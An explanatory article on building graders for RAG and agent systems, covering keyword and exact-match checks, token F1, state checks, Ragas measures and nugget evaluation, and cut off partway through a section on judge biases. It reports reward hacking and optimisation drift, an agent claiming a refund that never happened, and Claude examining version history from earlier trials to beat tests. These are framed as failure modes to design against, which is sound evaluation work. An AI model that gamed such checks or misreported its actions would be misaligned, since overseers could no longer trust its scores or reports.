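# Designing graders for RAG and agent systems, and how a keyword check can steer optimisation wrong

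## What graders are, and how RAG and agent systems are optimised against them

A grader is the logic that turns an AI system's output into a score or a pass/fail result. Developers need graders because a language model writes free text, and writes it a little differently each time, so they can't tell from a handful of replies whether a change made the system better. Two common kinds of product have this problem. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches passages from a document collection and has a language model answer from them. An agent is a language model that works over several steps, calling tools and changing an environment such as a database.

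### A support assistant, built two ways

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. A language model's training data will not include the shop's current returns policy, so a RAG system retrieves it from the shop's help pages. A developer first splits these pages into chunks, short passages that overlap slightly so that sentences near a boundary keep their context, and stores them in a searchable index. When a customer writes, a retriever selects the chunks that best match the question by shared words, similar meaning, or both. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower and more accurate model, to put the most relevant of these chunks first. The language model receives the top few chunks with the question and writes its answer from them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides the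 process into seven stages, including rewriting the question into better search queries, and advises that the model should abstain or ask for clarification when the evidence is insufficient.

The agent version can also act, using tools to look up an order, verify a customer's identity and issue a refund. The model chooses an action, a program around the model (the harness) carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and this repeats until the model replies. A plain RAG pipeline retrieves passages once and then generates an answer, even if the passages are poor. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agentic RAG, in which retrieval is one of several actions and the model can search again with a better query.

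### Tasks, trials and three kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines useful terms for testing such systems. A *task* is a single test with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success. For example, a customer whose parcel arrived five weeks ago asks for a refund, and the shop's policy allows 30 days. One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Developers run several trials per task because an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including tool calls and their results, and the *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end. The transcript may not match the outcome, as when an assistant writes that the refund is on its way but the shop's database has no record of one.

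A *reference answer* is an answer that somebody wrote or approved in advance to compare with the system's output. For agent tasks, Anthropic recommends a reference solution, a known working output that passes every grader, because it proves that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly.

Graders can be code, models or people. Code graders are programs that check, for example, whether the reply contains a certain phrase or whether the database now holds a refund of the right amount. Model graders, or model judges, are language models prompted to assess the output, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Human graders are people, preferably experts in the subject, who read and mark the output. In Anthropic's comparison, code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended text,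 but they cost more than code, can return different verdicts on the same output and need calibration against human judgement, which is slow and expensive to obtain.

One task can use several graders at once. Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is marked "resolved", that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The developer chooses whether the agent must pass every grader or only needs a weighted total above a threshold.

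### Four ways a score steers a system

Developers can use a grader's score to choose which version of a system to keep. The methods for choosing differ in how much optimisation pressure they put on the score. This pressure depends on how many candidates the method compares and how freely each candidate can change the system's behaviour.

The mildest form of optimisation is editing by hand, in which a developer rewrites a line of the prompt, reruns the tasks and keeps the change if the score went up. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start. The developer tries only a small number of versions, and one who reads transcripts will usually notice if the replies have become strange. The score still shapes the result. Anthropic warns that if the tests cover only questions on which an agent should search the web, the developer may end up with an agent that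 searches for almost everything. Its own team, working on web search in Claude, tested both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompt and the tests.

In a configuration search, a program chooses the system's settings. A RAG system has many settings, and they interact. For example, small chunks hold less text each, so the system must retrieve more of them. The search space in *RAISE* (2026), a benchmark of tuning methods, has four chunk sizes, four overlaps, two retrieval models, six retrieval depths, five weights for keyword matching, two rerankers, six reranking depths and three templates for rewriting the question, which makes 34,560 combinations. *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (2026) explores a space of 61,152. The program tests only some of the combinations and uses their scores to choose which to test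 next. In *Agentic AutoRAG*, Strand, Jakob and colleagues (2026) allowed each search method 30 trials, each of which scored one complete configuration on the same 100 questions. They then used 300 questions that the search had never used to re-score the configuration that each method returned.

The second set of questions is needed because choosing the highest-scoring configuration also selects for luck. Suppose thirty configurations each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. On 100 questions, a score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the thirty would score about 79% on average. All thirty answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. The settings being searched also limit how the grader can be exploited. Changing the chunk size cannot insert a phrase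 that the grader happens to reward, but changing the language model can, and the search space of Strand and colleagues includes 35 models.

An automatic prompt optimiser rewrites the prompt's wording. In OPRO, an early example that Strand and colleagues describe, a language model repeatedly receives a list of the prompts tried so far with their scores and proposes a better one. GEPA, a later optimiser, also feeds back reflections on what went wrong. A prompt can express almost any instruction, including one that raises the grader's score without helping the customer, and that instruction then applies to every future conversation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that wrote rationales for the defects it identified. One change to the prompt raised the share of rationales that a model judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new outputs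 had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, had not changed. A developer can at least read the new prompt, though a single line may change behaviour more than its length suggests.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, using the grader's scores for the model's replies as the reward. Each update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable and low-scoring kinds less probable. The grader may be a string comparison or a rubric, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) lists rubric rewards in science, health and general instruction-following. Over a training run, the grader marks far more replies than any person will read. Training can also make a behaviour common even if it was so rare in the original model that no one saw it in testing. The changed parameters, unlike a prompt, are hard to interpret by reading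 them.

Optimisation pressure generally increases in that order, from hand editing to reinforcement learning, but the amount of damage depends just as much on the grader's mistakes.

### When the score and the quality part company

The shop's target is for customers to get correct and useful help. Measuring that directly on every reply is impractical, so the score is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the target. A proxy can be wrong in two ways. The grader can accept a bad output, which is a *false pass*, or reject a good one, which is a *false fail*.

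A keyword check that passes any reply containing "30 days" can misgrade replies to the customer whose parcel arrived five weeks ago. It passes the incorrect reply "Yes, you are still within the 30 days" and fails the correct reply "Sorry, our thirty-day window has closed".

Such errors also occur in serious evaluations. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". Fixing the faults and using a less restrictive harness raised the score to 95%. The grader accounts for some of that gain, but Anthropic does not say how much. The evaluation group METR found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it in grading, so models that followed the instructions lost marks relative to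 models that ignored the stated goal.

In a benchmark, METR's fault only distorts a ranking, but in a training reward it would teach a model to disregard instructions. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that he and a colleague at the Bank of England had found a stable statistical relation in Britain between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for giving up direct limits on lending and steering by interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held for M1, a narrower measure. In other countries too, the relation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

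Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the usual wording, a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In his memoir's version, which is about governments, the regularity simply "will collapse". The best-known line, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

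A proxy can be wrong and still be safe to optimise. Wahi points out that if the score were always the true quality plus a constant, the highest-scoring reply would still be the best one. The risk depends on where the errors lie and whether the optimiser can reach them. Wahi shows this with a toy model of five possible outputs, each with a known true quality and a known proxy score between 0 and 1. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. The optimiser samples a number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the number sampled grows, the average true quality of the chosen output rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while its proxy score keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained models, with a gap between proxy and true reward that grows with the strength of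 optimisation. This pattern, in which the proxy rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, can be called optimisation drift.

In the other version of Wahi's model, the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so true quality falls from the start. Even a deliberately limited method, Wahi's stand-in for prompt editing, ends with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04, because the overrated output is easy to reach.

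The same grader's errors therefore do more harm when an optimiser works against it than when it only reports. Suppose that of every 100 replies from the shop's assistant, 70 are good and pass, 27 are bad and fail, and 3 are bad and pass. As a report, the score of 73 is three points too high, but if that error stays constant from week to week, the trend is still readable. An optimiser treats the 3 bad passes as successes to repeat. If some instruction made every reply a bad one that passes, the score would reach 100 with no good replies. Real systems rarely go that far, but each bad reply that starts to pass raises the score. False fails also do harm, because they push the system away from good replies that the grader rejects.

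A developer who starts using a grader's scores to choose between prompts, rather than just to report performance, is already optimising against it, with no new software needed. Developers usually vet a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people on a sample of ordinary replies, but that agreement rate is little guide to how the grader will perform under optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* argues that performance in reinforcement learning depends on how accurate the reward is among the highest-quality responses. Wahi makes a related point about judges in prompt optimisation, that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect the agreement rate and still come to dominate the optimised system's outputs. Testing on new questions will not reveal such mistakes if the same judge marks the answers.

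## The case for checking outputs with code

A developer who worries about hidden mistakes in a grader can write the grader in code. A code grader is often only a few lines long, so when it passes a bad reply, the developer can find the faulty line and correct it. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders, which always give the same output the same score, wherever they work. It recommends model judges where code isn't enough or the developer needs more flexibility.

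One argument for grading with code is volume. A search that tries 30 configurations on 100 questions produces 3,000 answers to grade, and reinforcement learning produces far more. A simple program can grade 3,000 answers in seconds at almost no cost. Breck, Burger and colleagues argued as early as 2000, in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, that a team that spends the day grading answers by hand has no time left to improve its system.

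Repeatability matters because developers are often looking for small improvements. A model judge's score can change between runs even if the answers are the same, but a code grader's score changes only if the answers do. A model judge may also give credit to a wrong reply because it sounds confident, while a program that searches the shop's database for a refund returns the same result however the reply is worded. This advantage is weaker for code graders that compare words, because they check only the wording.

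### Keywords and answer patterns

The loosest word check passes any output that contains a given word or phrase. In OpenAI's example, the question is what year Obama was first elected president, and the program only tests whether the reply contains "2008". A regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings, allows for some variation. On the shop's returns policy, the pattern `(30|thirty)[ -]days?` matches both "30 days" and "thirty-day". It therefore passes the correct reply about the closed "thirty-day window", which a plain search for "30 days" rejects. The pattern also passes the incorrect reply "Yes, you are still within the 30 days".

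Such patterns have a long history at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC added a question-answering track in 1999. Systems returned short snippets, at first of no more than 50 or 250 bytes, and human assessors marked them. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains why those marks are hard to reuse. In document search, every document has an identifier, so a program can easily tell whether the assessors have already judged a document that a new system finds. Different question-answering systems very rarely return exactly the same string, and a program can't easily tell whether a difference affects correctness. TREC therefore adopted what it called a "partial solution", supplying answer patterns for its questions and accepting a string as correct if it matched one.

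The questions suited the method because they had few possible answers. For the 198 questions of the 1999 track, an annotator working with Breck and colleagues wrote an answer key averaging 1.4 answers per question, 1.25 wordings per answer and 2.2 content words per wording. Questions beginning with "why" were harder. For one about why David Koresh had asked the FBI for a typewriter, the assessors accepted both a snippet about recording his revelations and one about writing them. A key that listed both verbs would still miss a correct answer that used "transcribe".

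Patterns have two other limits that matter for RAG. They cannot show whether the cited document supports the answer, and TREC's assessors began to mark answers without such support separately as "unsupported". Patterns also depend on which systems' answers were used to create them. Lin (2005) concluded that TREC's patterns and lists of relevant documents did not fairly and reliably assess systems that had not taken part in the original evaluation.

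### Exact match and token F1

Exact match (EM) scores an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences that should not count. In *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question-answering datasets, it deletes punctuation, whitespace and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Many scorers also convert the text to lower case, so that "The Netherlands." matches "netherlands".

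These rules miss some harmless differences. The human testers for *Quasar* lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". Normalisation can also delete too much. Breck and colleagues point out that a scorer that lower-cases text and then drops common words will delete "IN", the abbreviation for Indiana, and so reject a correct answer about where South Bend is.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016) used exact match and a more forgiving score, token F1, and later datasets such as *Quasar* adopted both. SQuAD has 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a span, a continuous piece of text from the passage. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions had to highlight the smallest segment that answered each one. In the development set, about 20% of the answers were dates or other numbers, 33% were proper nouns and only 4% were clauses. Each development and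 test question also has at least two further reference answers, and a system's answer gets the score of the reference it matches best. With answers this short and several references to match, a correct answer has a fair chance of an exact match.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Here a token is simply a word after normalisation, and a repeated word counts as shared only as often as it appears in both texts. The score combines two fractions:

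- Token precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the answer
- Token recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference
- Token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "30 days from delivery" and the shop's assistant replies "You have 30 days from the delivery date". Without the article, the reply has seven tokens, including all four in the reference. Precision is 4/7 (0.57), recall is 4/4 (1.00) and F1 is 0.73, while exact match is 0. The incorrect reply "60 days from delivery" shares three of its four tokens with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. It scores higher on F1 than the correct reply because it is shorter.

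A wrong answer can't score well by sharing words with the reference when the reference is a single word. If the reference is "1799", the answer "1789" shares no words with it and scores 0. Longer references are riskier, since a wrong answer can share most of their words and differ in the one that matters.

Token recall alone does not penalise a reply for being a full sentence, and in the example it ranks the correct reply first. It is also the older method. Breck and colleagues' grader, Qaviar, computed recall over stemmed content words and passed a response if its recall exceeded a threshold. When the question was who coined the term El Niño and the key was "Peruvian fishermen", a response that mentioned only a fisherman had a recall of 1/2. Breck and colleagues argued that they could ignore precision because TREC's limits kept responses to roughly constant length. Without such a limit,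 a system can raise its recall just by writing more, and a reply that offers both "30 days" and "60 days" gets full marks.

On the TREC responses, Qaviar agreed with the human assessors 93% to 95% of the time, but 85% of the responses were wrong, so a grader that failed every response would have agreed 85% of the time. Qaviar's ranking of the 41 submitted runs is better evidence. It put about 96% of pairs of runs in the same order as the official ranking, compared with about 98% for a single human assessor. It helped that the annotator had consulted the systems' responses when writing the answer key, but a development team can do the same with its own system.

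ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summaries, extends overlap counting to longer texts. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

### Scoring the retriever separately

In a RAG system, code can also grade the retriever before the language model writes anything. This is easier than grading answers because, as TREC notes, passages have identifiers, so the program compares labels and does not have to interpret text. Someone must first mark which passages are relevant to each test question.

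Recall@k is the fraction of the relevant passages in the collection that appear in the first k results. If a question about returning a gift needs both the returns policy and the page on gift receipts, and only the policy is in the top five, recall@5 is 0.5. Some developers use a looser version that gives 1 if any relevant passage is in the top k.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top the first relevant result appears. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or 0 if there is none, and MRR is the average over all questions. If the first relevant passage is at rank 1 for one question, at rank 4 for another and absent for a third, MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.42. TREC used MRR to score its question-answering runs, in which systems could return up to five ranked answers per question. Results after the first relevant one don't affect MRR,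 so recall@k is the better choice for questions that need several passages.

Retrieval scores help a developer find the cause of a failure. If the returns policy is never among the top five passages retrieved, no change to the answering prompt will supply it. Comparing these scores across configurations requires care, because changing the chunk size creates new passages with new identifiers, and relevance labels attached to the old chunks no longer apply. Labels attached to spans of the original document remain valid.

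### The graders that OpenAI offered

OpenAI built many of these methods into its developer platform for testing systems and for reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses the grade as the training reward. OpenAI's *Graders* describes string checks that return 0 or 1. Depending on the setting, a check passes an output that equals the reference, differs from it, or contains it. The "contains" check can also ignore case.

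Text-similarity graders returned a number instead. Developers could choose fuzzy matching, which tolerates misspellings, or overlap scores such as several versions of ROUGE and BLEU, which comes from machine translation. They could also choose cosine similarity, which compares embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning) and so does not depend on shared words. Other graders ran the developer's own Python code or prompted a model to give a score.

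For fine-tuning, developers could combine several graders in a formula. In OpenAI's example, the system extracts a person's name and email address into separate fields. The name gets a fuzzy match, the email address must match exactly, and the final score is the average of the two. Word matching suits this task because each field has one short correct value. The shop could likewise have its assistant fill in a field for the length of the returns window alongside its reply, although the reply could still be wrong when the field is correct.

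OpenAI also advises developers to prefer a score that rises smoothly as answers improve, since it shows which changes help. Token F1 does this better than exact match, which gives a near miss and a nonsensical answer the same 0. However, token F1 also gives wrong answers some reward.

OpenAI is now withdrawing these tools. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the end of its Evals platform on 3 June 2026, made existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and scheduled the shutdown of the dashboard and API for 30 November. The graders used for evaluation will shut down at the same time. Organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to it in May 2026, and remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

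OpenAI recommends moving evaluations to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs tests from a configuration file. In a migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells developers to recreate and verify each grader, and warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems. A code grader's scores are therefore repeatable only if its implementation stays the same. A team with a pass mark such as a ROUGE-L score of 0.40, the target in one example from OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, should check that mark again after the move. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that a release pipeline may still report a pass when its tests have not run.

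OpenAI's Python graders had no network access. They could inspect the text and tool calls in a reply to confirm that an assistant had requested a refund of the right amount, but could not query the shop's database to see whether the refund went through.

### Unit tests and state checks

Some code graders run the output or inspect its effects. A unit test runs software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Anthropic describes, gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects and then runs each project's tests. A solution is accepted only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. Two solutions could fix the same fault with different code and both be accepted. A grader can also run a database query and compare the rows it returns with the expected ones.

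A state check inspects the environment after an agent has finished. WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, includes checks of the website's underlying data. If the task is to place an order, the grader confirms that the order exists, because a confirmation page alone does not prove it. For the shop, the grader queries for a refund of the right amount on the right order.

The developer still has to specify the correct final state. For the customer whose parcel arrived five weeks ago, the database should contain no refund. For an eligible customer it should contain exactly one, and a check for at least one would pass an agent that issued two. Specifications can also be too narrow. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the tests assumed a particular location. In a flight-booking task from τ2-bench,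 another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and failed because the test did not allow for it.

Anthropic groups string matching and outcome verification together as code-based methods, but the two have different weaknesses. String matching treats certain words as evidence that a reply is correct, while outcome verification directly checks the result the developer cares about, regardless of the agent's wording.

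This difference matters more when a developer optimises against the score. A language model can write a keyword without doing the task it is meant to indicate. To pass a well-specified state check, an agent has to issue the refund or interfere with the test. Claude did interfere in some of Anthropic's internal tests, gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. Anthropic's remedy is to start every trial from a clean environment.

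Word matching is the right check when the requirement is specific words. A classifier that sorts customers' messages must return one of a fixed set of labels, such as "order_status" or "return_policy", so exact match grades it well. A keyword check can confirm that a reply includes a sentence the law requires or omits a customer's card number. Word matching also suits short facts, such as names and dates, if the answer key lists the accepted forms. For quantities, a program should compare numbers instead of strings. Breck and colleagues suggest accepting a range, so that 1.39 billion passes when the answer key says 1.4 billion.

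State checks and unit tests suit work that leaves a result a program can inspect, such as a refund, a booking, an edited file or working software. They do not cover what the agent told the customer. The agent may correctly withhold a refund but explain the decision badly, or give a reason that is not in the policy. The database does not record that mistake, and a good explanation can take too many forms for any list of phrases to cover.

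## The case for having a model judge the meaning

The customer whose parcel arrived five weeks ago needs to know that it is too late to return it. "Sorry, our thirty-day window has closed" and "I'm afraid you've missed the deadline by five days" both convey this, although they share hardly a word. "Good news, our thirty-day window has not closed" repeats most of the first reply but means the opposite. Any reader can tell which of these replies are right, and the argument for model judges is that a language model can do the same for thousands of replies. Anthropic similarly justifies using model judges on conversational agents on the grounds that even a simple question may have several correct answers.

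Judging is also easier than answering. The shop's assistant has to find the right policy, apply it to the customer's dates and explain the result. The judge receives the reply along with the policy or a reference answer, and only has to decide whether the two agree.

### What the Ragas measures compute

Teams building RAG systems often have no reference answers. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed three measures that need only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer.

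*Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. A model splits the answer into short statements, then reads them alongside the passages and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether each is supported. Suppose the shop's assistant replies "You can return it within 30 days, and return postage is free", and the retrieved page mentions the 30 days but not the postage. The page supports one of the two statements, so faithfulness is 0.5.

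To measure *answer relevance*, a model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of those questions and the embedding of the customer's real question. An incomplete or padded answer should produce questions less similar to the customer's, but the score doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

*Context relevance* grades the retriever. A model extracts the sentences in the retrieved passages that could help answer the question, and the score is the fraction of all the sentences that it extracts. If 2 of 20 sentences are useful, the score is 0.1. Es and colleagues want to penalise irrelevant sentences because long passages cost more to process and models use the information in them less effectively, especially when it is in the middle.

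Later software uses variants of these measures. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, scores the retrieved passages for precision and recall, and the answer for faithfulness and relevance. Low precision or recall suggests that the retriever returned irrelevant or incomplete material, while low faithfulness or relevance suggests that the language model made unsupported claims or missed the question.

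A fourth measure, *answer correctness*, does need a reference answer. Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, a page of the software's documentation, uses the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The calculation sorts the statements in the two texts into three groups:

- True positives (TP) appear in both texts: Einstein was born in 1879.
- False positives (FP) appear only in the answer: he was born in Spain.
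- False negatives (FN) appear only in the reference: he was born in Germany.

The factual score is TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)), which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5. This is the F1 formula applied to statements instead of words. Counting statements reverses the ranking from token F1, which scored the wrong reply "60 days from delivery" above a correct reply written as a full sentence. The factual score is 1 for the correct reply and 0 for the wrong one.

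The software then takes a weighted average of the factual score and the semantic similarity of the two texts. In an older version of Ragas, the default weights were 0.75 and 0.25, though developers can change them. If the two sentences about Einstein had a similarity of 0.9, the final score would be 0.6, which is 0.1 higher than the factual score alone, because the wrong answer is worded much like the right one.

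### Faithful but no help

Suppose the five-week customer asks "Can I still get a refund?" and the assistant replies "Refunds go to your original card and take five working days". The retrieved policy page contains both facts, so the reply scores 1.0 for faithfulness. The customer still doesn't know whether a refund is possible, and may conclude that one is on its way.

Answer relevance should fall, because the reply fits the question "How do you pay refunds?" better than the one the customer asked. But both questions are about refunds, so their embeddings may be close and the fall may be small. Answer correctness catches the failure, because the reply contains nothing from the reference answer, "No, the 30-day window has closed", and gets a factual score of 0. But somebody has to have written that reference answer first.

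An answer can also be faithful to an incorrect passage, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out. If the shop's index still holds an old policy with a 60-day window, the reply "Yes, you have 60 days" is fully faithful.

### Listing the facts a good answer needs

Nugget evaluation checks an answer against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. TREC introduced it in 2003 for questions that called for several facts from different documents, unlike the short factual questions of 1999. An assessor reads the relevant documents and writes a list of nuggets, each a fact that a reader can mark as present or absent. The assessor labels a nugget *vital* if a good answer has to include it, and *okay* if it is useful but not essential. The assessor then marks which nuggets each system's answer contains, judging by meaning, so an answer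 can earn a nugget without using any of its words.

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated both steps for TREC's 2024 RAG track, where systems answered 301 questions from Bing's search logs in up to 400 words each. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, has OpenAI's GPT-4o build and revise a list of at most 30 nuggets as it reads the relevant documents, with each nugget no longer than 12 words. GPT-4o then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, GPT-4o reads each answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

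One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Pradeep and colleagues show five of its automatic nuggets, four of them vital. A sample answer fully supported two of the vital nuggets, about rulers selling slaves to Europeans and about the rulers' importance to the scale of the trade. It partially supported a third, about exchanging slaves for firearms, and missed the fourth, about wars to capture more slaves. The track's main score gives no credit for partial support, so the answer would score 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, on these four nuggets alone.

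Nugget recall shows whether the facts are there, but not whether the cited sources back them up. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, describe an evaluation that measures both. It uses 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, whose documents are in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors read the relevant documents in the original languages and wrote 10 to 20 nuggets per request without any help from a language model. Each nugget was a question with a set of correct answers. A model then checked each sentence of a system's report for nuggets and compared the sentence with the documents it cited. The main formulas are:

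- Nugget recall = nuggets covered ÷ nuggets on the list
- Strict vital recall (the main score in the RAG track) = vital nuggets fully supported ÷ vital nuggets on the list
- Citation support = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

### How well automatic and human nugget scores agree

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings of 45 runs, where a run is one system's answers to the whole set of questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

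For 36 questions, human assessors edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted and then did the matching themselves. The fully automatic scores agreed well with theirs (tau was 0.89 on strict vital recall). For another 20 questions, the assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, and tau fell to 0.73. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order for the first set of questions and 86% for the second. Part of the drop comes from using fewer questions, since tau was 0.83 on a subset of 20 questions with edited nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have anchored the assessors who edited them. If so, 0.89 overstates how much people and the model agree independently.

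Agreement was much lower on single questions, where the average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is inadequate for debugging individual answers. A developer could still use it to choose between two systems, because averaging over many questions reduces the effect of errors that don't consistently favour one system.

The matching step caused only some of the disagreement. When GPT-4o matched nuggets that people had edited, average agreement on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-4o was also stricter than the human assessors with the same edited nuggets, finding full support in 27% of cases and partial support in 19%, compared with 36% and 7% for the assessors. Another model or prompt might behave differently. The study did not measure how often two human assessors would disagree, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between assessors.

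These results favour having people write the list and a model do the matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype tool built on that principle. Dietz argues that people who review a model's proposals under time pressure tend to approve them, so the expert has to act first. The expert reads anonymised system outputs in random order and highlights a passage or types a note about a fact that matters. A model then turns the note into a clear question. The tool also shows which outputs would match the question, so the expert can reword it if it is too broad or too narrow.

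In the TREC study, people took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about one hour to edit drafts. At those rates, 100 questions would take roughly 250 hours from scratch or 100 hours from drafts. But the team does this work once, and can then reuse the nuggets for every version of the system.

### Weighted rubrics and narrow questions

A rubric extends the nugget list in two ways: it can include things that a reply should not contain, and its criteria can carry different weights. Dietz sorts criteria into "must have", "should have" and "avoid", and lets the expert adjust the weight of each category. For the five-week customer, a rubric might look like this:

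| Criterion | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| States that the return window has closed | Must have | 5 |
| Gives the 30-day limit as the reason | Should have | 2 |
| Mentions the separate process for faulty items | Should have | 1 |
| Promises or implies a refund | Avoid | −6 |

The score is the total divided by 8, the most points a reply can earn. "Sorry, our thirty-day window has closed" meets the first two criteria and scores 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88. The reply about refunds reaching the customer's card implies that a refund is due, so it gets −6 points, which a developer would normally raise to 0.

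Weights create the risk that a reply can make up for a serious omission by collecting minor points. A reply that meets both "should have" criteria but never states that the window has closed still scores 3/8. Dietz considers a response without a must-have item unacceptable, and a developer can enforce this by failing any such reply. Partial credit makes more sense for stages of a task. In Anthropic's example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

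Es and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged faithfulness more accurately when it checked each statement in an answer than when it scored the whole answer. Human annotators chose the more faithful of two answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, and the researchers measured how often three methods using the model made the same choice. Splitting the answers into statements and checking each one matched the annotators 95% of the time. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 10 matched them 72% of the time, and asking it to pick the more faithful answer matched them 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

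The test was small, the model is now old, and one answer in each faithfulness pair came from a model that had not seen the page, which probably made the contrast easy to spot. The gap may not be as large with current judges. The results for the other measures suggest that it arose because the Ragas method asked the judge narrower questions. On context relevance, the method's prompt asks the model to pick out every useful sentence from a long text, which is a broader task. Its lead there was much smaller, matching the annotators 70% of the time against 63% for the 0-to-10 score.

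A judge that rates replies from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters, how many points to deduct for each fault and what a 7 means, all at once. Two replies with different faults can easily get the same rating. Es and colleagues broke such ties at random, which probably made the rating method less accurate. A judge that answers yes or no on one criterion has much less to decide, and a developer who doubts the verdict can check it against the text.

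The criterion still has to be clear. A judge asked "Is the reply helpful?" only has to answer yes or no, but it has as much to decide as it would if it were giving a rating. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. It suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and including an "Unknown" option so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to make up a verdict.

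Asking one question per call is expensive. A search that produces 3,000 answers, each judged on 20 criteria, needs 60,000 calls. Batching ten criteria per call, as AutoNuggetizer does, cuts this to 6,000, and Ragas checks all of an answer's statements together. Both methods still produce a separate verdict for each item, so a developer can batch the calls and keep the questions narrow. Separate verdicts can also miss faults in the answer as a whole, such as two paragraphs that contradict each other, unless the rubric has a criterion for them.

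### Order, length and self-preference

Critics of model judges point to biases that appear even when nobody is optimising against the score. The best measured is sensitivity to the order in which options are presented. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave judges 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair described an experiment from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a deliberate flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and chose the sounder plan each time.

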